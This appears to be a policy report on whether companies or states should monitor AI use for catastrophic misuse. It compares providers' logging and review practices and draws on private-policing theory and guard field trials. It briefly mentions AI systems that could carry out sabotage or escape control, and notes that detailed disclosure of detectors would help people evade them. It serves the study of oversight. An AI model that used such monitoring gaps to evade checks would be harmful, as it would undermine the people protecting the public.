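# Who should monitor AI use for catastrophic misuse: cloud and model providers, or states

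## What is monitored, and who is able to see it

Model providers, which run AI models and let customers use them through an app or a programming interface, scan requests for signs of dangerous use. Compute providers, which rent out the computers that train or run AI, record how much computing power each customer rents. Either kind of company can close an account it finds alarming and report it to the police. The companies mostly decide for themselves what to look for, whom to ban and what to report.

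States could take over some or all of this work. A company may miss a plot because finding plots earns it nothing, and it may ban an innocent customer who then has nowhere to complain. A state agency could compel answers and make arrests, which no company can do, but if it had access to everything people ask AI systems, it could also see the private thoughts of much of the population. In this report, monitoring means looking at who uses a service and how, to find misuse, and oversight means checking, directing and correcting those who do the monitoring.

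### Catastrophic misuse

Catastrophic misuse is the deliberate use of AI to cause mass casualties or comparable damage, for example with a biological weapon or an attack on critical infrastructure such as a power grid. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 independent experts, says that several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help novices build biological or chemical weapons.

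Those experts sort AI risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks such as job losses. Malfunctions include accidents and loss of control, in which an AI system operates outside anyone's control. Catastrophic misuse is a small part of malicious use, which also covers fraud, fake images and manipulation.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (April 2026 version) makes the same distinction between people and machines. One of its thresholds concerns models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use chemical or biological weapons, and another concerns AI systems that could carry out sabotage themselves. The company restricts and monitors its customers to guard against weapon-making, but checking customers would not help against sabotage by AI, so for that it has to monitor its own systems.

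There is less agreement on how much damage counts as catastrophic. Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" only for the most severe harms, such as "existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems", and declines to adopt any statutory definition. California's SB 53 sets specific thresholds. A nerve-gas attack that killed several hundred people would be catastrophic misuse in the sense of mass casualties, but it might not meet Anthropic's definition.

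Ordinary crime is harder to separate from catastrophic misuse, because the same staff look for both. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 in seven areas of harm, including scams, influence operations, hacking and biological misuse. Fraud is common and attempts at mass killing are very rare, so a good record of stopping fraudsters is weak evidence that a company is ready to stop someone planning a mass poisoning. The two may also look alike when first detected. Someone who asks how to get into a water company's network may be seeking a ransom, planning to contaminate the supply, or working under contract to test the company's defences.

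### The path of a request

Suppose that a customer of a laboratory-assistant app types a question about growing a virus. The app's maker adds its own instructions and passes the text to a model, which runs on chips in a cloud company's data centre. Curl and Rozenshtein (2026), in *Mapping AI Policy*, divide the whole supply of AI into seven stages, from chip designers to end users. These stages are roles, and one company can fill several: Google is a cloud, a data supplier, a model developer and the maker of an app. Each party can generally see only the components it manages itself, as *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (2026) points out. For the question about the virus, that normally comes to the following:

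| Party | Identity | Payment | Volume of computing | Text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| App maker | The user's account details | The user's | Requests per user | Yes |
| Model provider | The app maker; the user only if the app passes details on | The app maker's | Requests and their length | Yes, though contracts may limit storage and reading |
| Cloud selling ready-made models | Its own customer | Its customer's | Requests and their length | Depends on the model and the contract |
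| Cloud renting out bare machines | Its own customer | Its customer's | Measured precisely | Only by looking into the customer's data |
| Chip maker | The buyer of the chips | The sale of the chips | No | No |

The app's maker knows the most about the user, but it may be a tiny firm with no staff to review what users write. The model provider has safety staff but knows the user only through the app. When someone uses ChatGPT directly, OpenAI fills both roles, so it has the account details as well as the text.

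By default, OpenAI keeps prompts and responses sent through its programming interface for up to 30 days in abuse-monitoring logs. The logs may also include results from classifiers, programs that sort text by how dangerous it appears. Approved customers can have their content left out of the logs in exchange for taking responsibility for ensuring their own users follow OpenAI's rules. Another option lets OpenAI run automated checks on these customers' text while promising not to retain it. OpenAI can withdraw a customer's exemption if it needs to investigate or prevent a severe risk, but it gives the customer written notice first, which could alert a suspect.

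A cloud company that sells ready-made access to a model handles the text users send and receive, so it acts as a model provider even if another company built the model. Amazon Web Services (AWS) does this through Bedrock. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, AWS stores all traffic to Anthropic's models Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 for up to 30 days, and its staff may read whatever the classifiers flag. For OpenAI's closed models, it stores only the flagged traffic. It stores nothing for Claude Opus 4.8, according to AWS's *Data retention*. The company that built the model does not receive the text in any of these cases.

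That rule is recent. In June 2026, InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* reported that customers could use Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock only if they agreed to send their prompts and outputs to Anthropic for 30 days' storage and human review. AWS now lists that setting as outdated and does the reviewing itself. Google still requires users of Claude Fable 5 on its cloud to share their data with Anthropic. On Microsoft's cloud, Microsoft stored prompts for up to 30 days and OpenAI had no access to them, according to *Azure OpenAI Data Retention Privacy 2025* (Singh, 2025), a Microsoft employee's answer to a customer. Which company can read a dangerous request therefore depends on the cloud the app's maker chose.

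What is monitored also depends on the customer's bargaining power. For most of its own models, Google by default does not log suspicious prompts from customers who have a master agreement with it. AWS lets eligible enterprise customers use Claude Fable with no storage at all until the end of 2026. These are probably the customers whose identity the clouds know best, which is a reason to exempt them, but the exemptions also cover any malicious employee of such a customer.

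Cloud providers also rent out bare machines, on which customers run whatever software they like. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) examines what a provider can learn about such a customer. The provider knows who pays and has basic technical data on how the customer uses the hardware. From this information, it can probably tell whether the customer is training or running a large model, and how much computing power the work uses. It cannot tell what data the model was trained on without direct access to the customer's code and data. Confidential computing, a hardware protection that stops the cloud operator from reading data during processing, would block that access.

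The volume of computing a customer uses is a useful clue only for detecting a developer who is training a powerful model in secret. Such training would run up a large bill, and Heim and colleagues had in mind the few firms that run workloads costing tens or hundreds of millions of dollars. A person who asks an existing model for help with a pathogen uses a trivial amount of computing. Curl and Rozenshtein note, however, that a cloud provider can immediately cut off a customer it already suspects, as a bank freezes an account.

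Chip makers know who bought their chips and little else. Researchers have proposed building mechanisms into chips that would show regulators when someone carries out a large training run. But hardware-level restrictions would affect a vaccine project and a weapons project alike.

The state does not automatically receive information at any point along this path. *Closing the Remote Access Loop*, in Issues in Science and Technology, recounts how Shenzhen University, which has links to the Chinese government, used restricted Nvidia chips remotely through AWS, and how the case came to light only because Reuters journalists combed through Chinese procurement documents. The case involved access to restricted technology, not a planned attack. Still, AWS had a paying customer of obvious interest to the US government, and the government did not learn of it through any regular channel.

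### Open-weight models

All of this assumes that the user reaches the model through somebody else's service. Anyone can download the files of an open-weight model and run it without its maker seeing the use. If the person with the question about the virus runs such a model on a computer at home, the text never leaves that computer, so no app maker, model provider or cloud provider can see it. The seller of the computer knows only about the sale. The developer cannot recall the files after release, and users can remove the safeguards more easily than they can defeat those of a closed model.

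When a customer runs an open-weight model on rented machines, the cloud provider has the same limited view as it has of anyone who rents bare hardware. Some clouds also offer open-weight models as a ready-made service, and they could choose to inspect the text. AWS stores flagged traffic for OpenAI's closed models but exempts two of OpenAI's open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b.

A government agency that took over monitoring from the model provider would be no better able to see how AI is used on a home computer. It could monitor purchases of laboratory supplies, for instance, but that would not be monitoring AI use.

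Monitoring closed models therefore covers a dangerous capability only until open-weight models acquire it. In 2025 the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by about a year or somewhat less, according to an index of 39 benchmarks from the research group Epoch AI. A general index is a rough guide to skill with pathogens, where the lag may be longer. Developers can also filter dangerous material out of the training data. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* rates this as ten times more effective against later harmful retraining than defences added at the end, but it is uncertain how well such measures withstand real attackers. Monitoring is still useful in the meantime, since Anthropic's case files describe many offenders who used a monitored model although unmonitored ones were available.

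### Four arrangements and eight functions

Companies and states can share the task of monitoring AI use in four broad ways. The first is voluntary monitoring, in which a company writes its own rules and may change them. Anthropic calls its *Responsible Scaling Policy* a voluntary framework. The policy's version history lists four versions between February and May 2026, the last of which revised the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons (Anthropic, 2026).

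When the law requires monitoring, the company still does the monitoring but can be penalized for neglecting it. The law might require a cloud provider to verify its customers' identities, or a model provider to report certain findings. Heim and colleagues point out that compute providers already have such duties for child sexual abuse material.

When a company monitors use under state supervision, a public authority also checks how well the company does it. The authority can inspect records, test the detection system and order changes without routinely reading customers' conversations itself. Anthropic favours something similar for safety analyses across the industry, with third parties deciding which developers must make a case that their systems are safe and whether that case is good enough.

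Direct monitoring by the state removes the company's discretion. An agency collects or receives the data, searches it by its own criteria and decides whom to pursue.

Few real systems fit one of these descriptions throughout, because monitoring involves several jobs that different bodies can do: writing the rules on what counts as dangerous, checking who customers are and what risk they pose (a know-your-customer check), detecting misuse, investigating it, and cutting off access. On Google's cloud, classifiers flag prompts, authorised employees may read the flagged prompts and ask the customer to explain, and a customer who fails to fix the problem may lose access. Private firms already divide these jobs among themselves. For Claude Fable on Bedrock, Anthropic requires that humans be able to review traffic, AWS employs the reviewers, and the customer is responsible for its end users.

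Referring means reporting a user to the police or another authority. Anthropic shares intelligence with authorities "where appropriate", which lets Anthropic set the threshold. Following up is what the authority does next, such as visiting the user, getting a search warrant or making an arrest. It may also find that the user was doing something harmless, such as writing a novel. The company has no powers at this stage, and it never learns whether it was right unless the police report back. Police may also share intelligence with a cloud provider, which may then cut off a customer without having detected anything itself.

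The eighth function is hearing complaints from people the system has wrongly flagged, banned or reported. AWS directs customers with questions to their account team or its support desk, both of which are part of the company that made the decision.

Direct evidence on who does these jobs best is scarce. No AI-enabled catastrophe has tested any of the four arrangements, and real attempts are so rare that a company with a useless detector could keep a clean record for years. Companies also hold most of the records and choose which cases to publish. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls this problem an "evidence dilemma", in which governments that act early may adopt measures that fail or do harm, while those that wait for proof may leave people exposed. Most of the evidence is indirect and comes from older kinds of monitoring, such as guarding stations, screening bank payments, moderating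 social media and intercepting communications, where researchers and auditors have had some chance to count misses and false alarms.

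## Theories of private security and plural policing

Private security is the protection of people and property, and the enforcement of rules, by companies rather than the public police. Plural policing is the wider arrangement in which public, private and voluntary bodies share that work. Criminologists have debated both for more than forty years, mostly over whom private guards serve and who can hold them accountable. The same arguments apply to companies that monitor how people use AI.

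### Policing on private property

Clifford Shearing and Phillip Stenning gave the best-known early account of private security at a 1982 seminar in Canberra, printed in *Policing and Private Security* (Rees 1983). They found that by 1975 private security staff in Canada slightly outnumbered the public police. These staff worked mainly on what they called mass private property, meaning large sites that companies own but need the public to visit, such as shopping centres, office complexes and campuses. One such complex in Toronto had about 600 shops.

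The guards' powers puzzled the two researchers. In law, guards had no more power to arrest or search people than any other citizen, and many employers forbade them to use even that, because mistakes led to damages claims and an arrest brought in the police. Yet they watched guards search bags at random and question employees who risked their jobs if they refused to answer. The guards could do this because they acted for the owner of the site, who may turn away almost anyone without giving a reason and may make a search a condition of entry. The police, by contrast, generally need reasonable grounds for suspicion. The law gave owners these wide powers to protect people's privacy at home, but companies were now using them to intrude on the privacy of the public.

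Shearing and Stenning called consent to searches by private security a legal fiction. When a sign at the door of a department store warns that guards may search bags at the exit, a customer who reads it and walks in has in theory agreed. If he changes his mind inside and protests loudly at the exit, the law will probably still treat the search as one he agreed to. It will probably also treat a cashier as having agreed to bag searches if her union accepted them, even if she voted against the deal.

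An AI service fits this part of their account well. A company owns the service, invites the public to use it, and sets conditions in its terms of use. Those terms let the provider scan everyone's text without suspecting anyone in particular, much as the store searches every bag. The user's consent is often weaker than the shopper's. Someone who uses a laboratory-assistant app has agreed to the app maker's terms and may not know which company runs the model behind it. An employee who uses the firm's account is in the cashier's position, because somebody else accepted the terms.

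Shearing and Stenning also held that private security has a client-defined mandate, meaning it serves the purposes of whoever pays for it. Lister and Jones (2016), in *Plural Policing and the Challenge of Democratic Accountability*, add that people who do not pay may suffer from the arrangement and have no forum for complaint.

Clients of private security usually care more about loss than crime. Security staff in the Canadian research seldom used the word "crime". They spoke of loss, which included theft, fire hazards and absenteeism. One large plant near Toronto kept losing portable power tools from its workshops. Its managers considered calling the police, but staff would have had to spend time as witnesses, the plant would probably have lost trained workers, and the thefts would probably have started again after a lull. Instead, they set up a library from which employees could borrow tools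 for evenings and weekends. This solved the problem without punishing anyone and saved the plant money.

*Private Security* (Shearing and Stenning, 1983) describes private policing as relying on an organisation's own resources for its sanctions. A company can, for instance, take away a person's job or access to its premises. *The New Structure of Policing* (Bayley and Shearing, 2001) uses gates as a metaphor for this. A guard may keep people out for having bare feet, carrying a skateboard or swearing, whereas a government can banish people only by imprisoning them, and only after a court has found that they broke the law.

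AI providers work in much the same way. They block answers and close accounts, but they cannot punish anyone. Some of their control is built into the product. *From the Panopticon to Disney World* (Shearing and Stenning, 1997) uses the example of a theme park whose design and management steer visitors with their consent. A model that declines to explain how to grow a pathogen also controls its user by design, though the user may be less willing than the park's visitors.

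### Where an AI service differs from a shopping centre

The comparison with private security fails because the harm falls on different people. A shop that lets in thieves loses its own goods, so it has good reason to pay for guards. Most victims of a released pathogen would have no contract with the AI company whose model helped make it, so the company has an incentive to spend too little on preventing misuse.

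Suppose, for example, that extra monitoring costs a provider $10 million a year and lowers the yearly chance by 0.1 percentage points of an attack that would do $100 billion of damage. The monitoring saves society an expected $100 million a year, ten times its cost. But if the provider would lose only $5 billion from the attack, through lawsuits and lost business, the monitoring saves it an expected $5 million a year. A provider that considered only its own finances would not pay for it.

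Real companies also respond to other pressures. Their managers may fear new regulation, and many of their staff do not want to help kill people. Managers may also fear that an attack could turn the public against the whole industry, but this motive is weaker than it seems because each company benefits from its rivals' caution and can leave some of the expense to them.

Customers, by contrast, push companies to monitor less. Shearing and Stenning observed that a clothing shop cannot put cameras in its changing rooms because shoppers would go elsewhere. Large business customers have similarly obtained exemptions from the storage and human review of what they type into AI models. This pressure protects shoppers' privacy with little harm to others, but when AI customers gain privacy, strangers bear much of the added risk.

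A remedy like the tool library would not be enough either. It worked because the plant cared only about its own tools. A provider that closes the account of someone planning a mass poisoning ends its own part in the plan, but the planner can move to a rival service or download an open-weight model. Someone then has to find the planner, and only the state has the powers to do that. Exclusion is also harder to enforce online than at a shopping centre, where a guard may remember a face. A banned user can try again with a new name and payment card unless the provider checks identities well.

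Exclusion can also be unjust. A provider that bans an innocent customer loses one subscription, but the customer may lose a tool their business depends on. The High Court of Australia considered a similar imbalance in 1979, after a trotting club had banned a man from racetracks with little warning or explanation. He won on narrow grounds. Justice Murphy went further and argued that an indefinite ban from a public racecourse was an exercise of "public power subject to due process". Most of the court did not adopt that view, but Shearing and Stenning thought the law might move towards it. Murphy's reasoning depended on how far an owner's rights affect the public, so it would be stronger if the few companies with the best models began to share lists of banned users.

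### Who authorises policing and who provides it

By 2001 Shearing, now writing with David Bayley, thought "privatisation" too simple a word for what had happened to policing. Bayley and Shearing separated those who authorise policing from those who provide it. The authorisers decide what protection is needed and take responsibility for organising it, and the providers do the work. Either can be public or private, which gives four combinations:

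| Authorised by | Provided by | Example from policing | Possible example from AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| State | State | City police patrol the streets | An intelligence agency searches AI logs itself |
| State | Company | A town council hires private guards | A law obliges cloud companies to verify customers' identities |
| Company | State | A business pays off-duty police officers to stand guard in uniform | A model provider asks a government laboratory to assess a flagged conversation about a virus |
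| Company | Company | A shopping centre hires a guard firm | Anthropic requires that humans can review traffic on Amazon's cloud, and Amazon employs the reviewers |

Whether states should monitor AI use is thus two questions: who decides what to look for, and who does the looking.

Bayley and Shearing argue that governments must still protect three public interests, whoever does the policing: justice, equal protection and quality of service. To do so, governments should keep three functions. The first is regulation, which can mean supervising a company's own rules as well as issuing commands. The second is auditing how good the protection is and who receives it, although Bayley and Shearing doubted that any government yet had the capacity to do this. The third is helping useful kinds of policing to grow, for instance through subsidies or by coordinating different providers.

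An auditor can assess security guards by counting burglaries before and after the guards start work. Attempts at mass killing are too rare for this comparison, so an auditor of AI monitoring would have to plant fake plots and check whether the provider noticed them.

Bayley and Shearing also acknowledged that the usual explanations for the growth of private policing were largely untested, and they still listed whether it had made people safer as a topic for research. Their framework helps an inspector see where the interests of a company and the public diverge, but it does not estimate how often companies miss real dangers or shut out innocent people. The theorists of the 1980s and 1990s mostly argued from observation and law, though researchers later measured some effects of guards in field trials.

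### One node among many, or an anchor

Theorists of plural policing agree that the state no longer polices alone, and probably never did, but they disagree about whether it should have a special place among policing bodies.

Shearing and his later co-authors developed a view called nodal governance. A node is any site, such as a company, a residents' group or a government department, where people pool knowledge and resources to try to shape events. In *A nodal perspective of governance*, Holley and Shearing treat the state as an important node but give no node priority in advance. Researchers have to find out in each case who governs and how. They look at how the people at a node think about a problem, what methods and resources they have, and which institutions let them use these.

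The best argument for this view is that knowledge and capacity often lie outside the state. Shearing and others point to "peace committees" in Zwelethemba, South Africa, where residents of a poor community discussed and worked out solutions to local disputes themselves. A network may even strengthen a weak state. Holley and Shearing cite research by Peter Drahos on patent offices in developing countries, which can hold their own against multinational companies only when they get outsiders to help examine patents.

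Ian Loader and Neil Walker, by contrast, defend the state in *Civilizing Security* against four charges from sceptics: that it meddles, takes sides, imposes a single culture and is an idiot. One chapter, *The necessary virtue of the state* (Loader and Walker 2009), describes security as a "thick public good". Individuals cannot produce or maintain it independently of the society they live in, so the public must provide a significant part of it. Loader and Walker call the resulting arrangement anchored pluralism. Many bodies may supply security, but the state authorises and oversees them and holds the network to the public interest.

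*The 'three pillars model of regulation'*, by Stiernstedt, Button and colleagues, summarises three objections to leaving security to a market. Competition may fill the market with cheap services that leave people less safe. The people in most danger may be least able to pay. And when people buy security separately, they lose some of the trust and solidarity that equal protection depends on.

Stiernstedt and colleagues reply that this contrast is too sharp. Public police have ignored some groups and violated the rights of racial minorities, while private guards sometimes serve the public. A guard who ignores an incident next door may be acting responsibly, because the guard may lack the training to help or the incident may be a ruse to draw the guard away. Defenders of the state answer that its failures are a reason to reform it. Adam Crawford and Stuart Lister argue that no other node has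 the state's symbolic authority or capacity to regulate, and Lucia Zedner warns that handing power to communities may encourage vigilantes.

Part of the disagreement between the nodal school and Loader and Walker arises because they address different questions, so both can be right. Scarpello (2016) points out in *The partial turn to politics in plural policing studies* that the nodal school mainly describes how policing works and how to improve it, while Loader and Walker argue about how it ought to work. Scarpello also complains that neither side explains why some bodies gain power in a given place and others do not.

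AI monitoring looks nodal in practice, since app makers, model providers and clouds share the work. The nodal theorists' point about knowledge is strong here, because a state agency trying to recognise a dangerous conversation about a virus would need the text and probably the provider's help. But their approach offers little to people who belong to no node, such as a possible victim of an attack, who has no contract to renegotiate or account to cancel. The state is the obvious representative for those people, which supports Loader and Walker's view of who should set the duties, even if companies do the detecting.

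Two difficulties remain for an anchor of this kind. First, a government that defines dangerous use of AI could stretch the definition to cover its critics. The theory answers this in principle by requiring the state itself to be under democratic control, but that does not help people whose state is undemocratic. Second, the effects of oversight cross borders. Bayley and Shearing worried that multinational security firms would let decisions made abroad shape who gets protection at home. Similarly, an American agency overseeing an American AI company would answer to American voters, though the victims of an attack could live anywhere.

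### Seven democratic criteria

In 1996 Trevor Jones, Tim Newburn and David Smith proposed seven criteria for judging how democratically a society governs its police. Lister and Jones apply them to plural policing in England and Wales. Each suggests a question for an AI provider:

| Criterion | Meaning for policing | Question for an AI provider |
|---|---|---|
| Equity | Groups and individuals share benefits and harms fairly | Do large customers escape checks that everyone else faces? |
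| Service delivery | Policing is effective and efficient | How many planted test plots does the monitoring catch? |
| Responsiveness | Policing reflects the wishes of the people it serves | Has anyone except a paying customer changed what the company looks for? |
| Distribution of power | No small group controls policy | Can an outsider overrule a decision not to report a user? |
| Information | The public and the authorities know who polices and how | Does the company publish how many users it flags, bans and reports? |
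| Redress | People with a grievance can take it to a formal, external body | Can a banned user appeal to someone the company does not employ? |
| Participation | The public takes part in decisions | Do possible victims have a say in when the company goes to the police? |

The criteria can conflict, and different systems of policing rank them differently. For example, the public cannot judge a detector it knows nothing about, but a full description would help people evade it. Bayley and Shearing mention that known armed robbers attended an Australian security firm's course on installing burglar alarms to learn how to bypass the alarms. Publishing totals of bans and reports avoids most of this danger.

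Private policing is often inequitable because it protects those who can pay rather than those most at risk. AI monitoring partly reverses this pattern, since the richest customers can negotiate for less scrutiny, but the risk still falls on people outside the contract. Lister and Jones describe a privately funded scheme in northern England that contractually bound the police to give one area extra cover. People in a neighbouring village felt that they had lost police officers and that the scheme had pushed crime into their village. If one AI provider tightens its monitoring, dangerous users may likewise move to a provider with weaker checks.

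The theorists expected competition in service delivery to bring innovation and better value, but rivals may also refuse to cooperate. Crawford and colleagues found in a 2005 study in northern England that patrol services shared little information with each other. Some council wardens feared that residents would stop trusting them if they seemed too close to the police. AI companies have a similar reason to keep their distance from the police, and a plotter who spreads questions across several providers benefits when those providers do not share information. However, Lister and Jones warn that private bodies that share information without regulation could become a "reserve arsenal" of social control for the state.

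Members of the public have fewer formal ways to complain about private guards than about the police, and few use the ones that exist. But a client can quickly drop a bad security firm, and the firm can sack a bad guard, whereas dismissing a police officer is slow and difficult. The threat of losing business helps only people who have business to withdraw. A large customer whom an AI provider wrongly suspects can threaten to leave, but a single subscriber has little leverage, and a person whom the provider failed to protect has none.

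### Licences, boards and commissions

The Private Security Industry Act 2001 created the Security Industry Authority, which licenses guards, door supervisors, bodyguards and several other kinds of security worker in England and Wales. Applicants must have training and pass a criminal record check. Working without a licence is an offence, and so is employing someone who lacks one, but the Act set up only a voluntary scheme for security companies.

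Critics cited by Lister and Jones call the regime too narrow because it leaves out in-house guards, and regard the voluntary scheme for companies as weak self-regulation. Lister and Jones add that licensing individual workers ignores how public and private bodies work together. When they wrote, the government planned to license firms instead of individuals and leave staff checks largely to the firms.

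A law modelled on the UK's Private Security Industry Act 2001 would miss most AI monitoring, because its exemption for in-house guards would cover the safety staff that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic employ. Vetting individual reviewers also would not address the main worry, that a company may spend too little on monitoring or look for the wrong things. Licensing the company and testing its detection system would address this better.

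Licensing also requires an authority that can enforce it. Shearing and Stenning report that, in a 1971 survey of American agencies that regulated private security, half of those that replied did not have enough staff to do their work. After private investigators in Ontario obtained confidential government records, a royal commission found that the branch responsible for the investigators had seen itself mainly as "an automatic licensing bureau".

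Other reformers want a body that oversees public and private policing together. Loader, in *Governing policing in the 21st Century*, proposed local, regional and national commissions that would plan policing, award contracts, inspect the results and use public money to buy services for poor areas. Voters would elect some members, and others would be appointed so that a range of social groups had a voice. In 1999 the Patten Commission, which reviewed policing in Northern Ireland, similarly proposed a policing board that would regulate every agency providing security, not just the police. The Law Commission of Canada's *In Search of Security* (2002) raised the possibility of community boards that would regulate both public and private policing.

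A commission for AI could inspect model providers and clouds against one standard. It could also pay for monitoring at small app makers that cannot afford it, as Loader's commissions would buy patrols for poor areas. It would need technical experts, and if it were local, it would have little power over a company that operates worldwide. But a commission could give seats to people who are not customers, which a contract between a provider and its users cannot do.

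The choice of regulator matters as much as its powers. Ian Blair, a senior London police officer, suggested that the police should train and accredit private patrols. Loader objected that this would make a provider the regulator. England and Wales later adopted a voluntary version, and by the end of 2010 police forces had accredited only 2,219 people, most of them council employees. The elected police and crime commissioners who oversee local forces were another candidate, but Jones and Lister (2015), in *The Policing of Public Space*, found that they had not yet become effective overseers of plural policing. Lister and Jones also object that commissioners should not regulate a market in which they buy services. By the same reasoning, a government department that buys AI services in bulk should not oversee the companies' monitoring, and neither should an intelligence agency that wants their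 logs.

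## Field trials of private guards

Bayley and Shearing left open whether private policing makes people safer. Researchers have since tested this by comparing crime in places with and without extra patrols. The most rigorous test of ordinary guards took place at English railway stations in 2016.

### The railway station trial

For *Lowering the threshold of effective deterrence*, Ariel, Bland and Sutherland (2017) worked with South West Trains, which ran 206 stations in south-west England and around London. They left out London Waterloo, which was far busier than the rest, and chose the 41 stations with at least one crime a month over the previous year. They randomly assigned 21 to receive extra patrols and kept the other 20 as controls.

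The company's 30 guards wore uniforms, carried no weapons and had no power to detain or arrest anyone. The researchers used police records to pick out the few spots in each station, such as a platform or a cycle shed, that accounted for at least half of its crime. At the 21 treated stations, guards were to visit these spots as often as possible and stay for 15 minutes each time. They still responded to incidents at the control stations, but nobody told them which stations were controls.

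Each guard carried a GPS and Wi-Fi tracker that logged every arrival at and departure from a target location. Guards made about 70% more visits a day to the treated stations than to the control stations and spent 42% more minutes there. The paper's abstract gives these differences as 41% and 29%, which are percentages of the treated stations' figures. The extra patrols totaled only 82 hours, or about four hours per station over six months. The average visit lasted about four minutes, and by August the control stations were getting slightly more patrol time than the treated ones.

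According to the abstract, victims reported 16% fewer crimes across the treated stations, a statistically significant fall, but the detailed results are weaker. After adjustment for earlier crime, treated stations averaged 36.3 victim-reported crimes and control stations 40.1, a difference of about 9%. If the patrols had no effect, a gap at least this large would occur by chance about 7% of the time, above the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. Crime was about 21% lower in the parts of the stations outside the target locations, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. There was no difference at the target locations themselves. Ariel and colleagues suggest that offenders could not predict where a guard would appear and so avoided the whole station, but this does not explain why crime did not fall at the locations the guards visited.

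Victim-reported crime rose in both groups, from 47.7 to 51.2 per station where guards patrolled more and from 25.7 to 36.7 at the control stations. Because the treated stations started with nearly twice as much crime, some of the apparent benefit may be crime levels in the two groups converging, as they might have without the extra patrols. The statistical model also allowed for less variation between stations than the data suggest, so the true margin of error is probably wider. The trial is reasonable evidence that guards prevent some crime, but it does not establish how much.

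### Crimes that victims report and crimes that police find

Police detected more crimes, although victims reported fewer. At the target locations, there were about 44 detections at the treated stations and 25 at the controls. The abstract gives this as a 49% increase, again using the treated figure as the base. Relative to the controls, detections nearly doubled after adjustment for earlier crime, but across whole stations the treated and control groups barely differed.

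The two measures can move in opposite directions because they count different kinds of offences. A person whose bicycle is stolen can report the theft whether or not a guard was nearby, so a fall in reports usually means a fall in thefts. Hardly anyone reports a drug sale or ticket fraud, so these offences are recorded only if someone looks for them. Extra patrols can therefore prevent some offences and uncover more of the rest. The same pattern appears in the guards' own logs, with 16.5 public-order incidents per ten million passengers at treated stations and 6.9 at the controls.

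Victims' reports are not a perfect measure either. Ariel and colleagues note that people may report more crime when guards are present.

Like police detections, an AI provider's bans and referrals go up when the company looks harder. If a provider bans twice as many accounts this year for questions about pathogens, there may be twice as many plotters, or a more sensitive classifier may be catching more innocent users, such as novelists. Theft victims provide a separate count for checking the guards' work, but a plot still in preparation has no victims, so nobody outside the company can provide one.

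### Other studies of unarmed patrols

Few researchers had studied guards before the railway trial. In *Reconceptualizing Public Area Surveillance and Crime Prevention*, Welsh, Mudge and Farrington (2010) reviewed evaluations of guards and several other ways of watching public places. Only three of the twelve evaluations that met their standards were about guards. All three took place mainly in car parks, and none assigned sites at random. Two found less vehicle theft, but each compared one guarded site with three others. The third, in Rotterdam, found no significant effect. Welsh and colleagues concluded that guards were "promising" against vehicle crime in car parks.

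Later results are mixed. In 2013 residents of Lower Rockridge, a neighbourhood in Oakland, California, crowdfunded a patrol after an armed robbery. One or two unarmed guards patrolled for 35 to 45 hours a week and were told to watch and call the police. Fabbri and Klick (2021), in *The Ineffectiveness of ‘Observe and Report’ Patrols on Crime*, compared the neighbourhood with a weighted mix of other Oakland police beats that matched its earlier crime trend. Crime dropped at first, but the difference disappeared within six months. Fabbri and Klick think offenders learned the guards could do no more than any resident with a phone, though they had no direct evidence of what offenders thought.

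The organisation that ran the patrols reported a more favourable result, a fall of almost a quarter in burglaries and robberies. Fabbri and Klick attribute that figure to a poor comparison with the rest of Oakland, where crime had followed a different trend. AI companies that evaluate their own monitoring have a similar incentive to choose flattering comparisons.

In *A study of security guard deployment and crime reduction in three locations*, Chrysoulakis, Gerell and Jakobsson (2024) checked whether daily crime figures changed when guards began patrolling parts of Malmö and Helsingborg, Sweden. They found no overall effect, but acknowledged that their data could not rule one out.

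A new study from San Francisco is more encouraging. *Civilianized safety practitioners reduce crime and disorder* (Stuart, Moore and Janulis, 2026) evaluated Urban Alchemy, a non-profit that posts unarmed staff, most of them former prisoners, at 41 intersections. Recorded crime fell relative to other intersections, especially offences linked to mental illness and addiction, but property crime did not change. GrowSF, a local advocacy group, puts the overall fall at 20% in *Urban Alchemy Study Finds Fewer Police Reports, Not Necessarily Less Crime* (2026), but objects that the daytime effect is no longer statistically significant when adjacent intersections are excluded from the comparison, and that some crime may have moved elsewhere. Such movement is plausible, since the staff's work includes persuading drug dealers to relocate. The staff also try to settle trouble before anyone calls the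 police, which could lower recorded crime even if people behaved no better.

### Business districts and university police

Studies of privately funded patrols in American cities show larger effects. These studies are natural experiments, which use a change or boundary that the researchers did not create.

A business improvement district is a non-profit body through which property owners tax themselves to pay for local services such as street cleaning and guards. In *Public Safety Through Private Action*, Cook and MacDonald (2011) followed 1,072 Los Angeles neighbourhoods from 1994 to 2005. By the end, 30 districts covered 179 of them. The districts began in different years, so Cook and MacDonald could compare each neighbourhood before and after it joined, allowing for trends in the wider area. Serious crime fell by about 28 offences per neighbourhood a year, or 11%, and robbery fell by 18%.

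Districts also spend money on cleaning and cameras, which might explain some of the fall. But total crime showed no clear change in districts that spent nothing on security, and each extra $10,000 of security spending per neighbourhood went with about three fewer crimes. Cook and MacDonald estimate that the benefit to society was about 20 times the cost.

These patrols had more official support than the ones in Oakland. The Hollywood district employed armed former police officers, who made citizen's arrests and worked closely with the city police. The city could audit a district or close it, and property owners had to vote again after five years to keep it. The Los Angeles results are therefore evidence for private patrols under public supervision, rather than for companies acting alone.

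Some universities pay for their own police officers, who carry guns and can make arrests. The University of Pennsylvania keeps at least 16 on patrol in part of Philadelphia, in addition to the city police. MacDonald, Klick and Grunwald (2016) compared blocks just inside the patrol boundary with similar blocks just outside it. Crime was 43% to 73% lower inside, depending on the type, according to *Neighborhood*, a summary of the study by the research centre CEBCP.

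*The Short- and Long-Run Effects of Private Law Enforcement* (Heaton, Hunt and colleagues, 2016) used the same method in Chicago, where a university force roughly doubled the police presence. Areas just outside its border had 55% more crime than those just inside. Yet when the force expanded into new blocks, crime there did not change in the short term. Heaton and colleagues suggest that offenders may take years to notice a new patrol. Alternatively, the two sides of the old border may have differed in other ways.

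### Whether crime moves elsewhere

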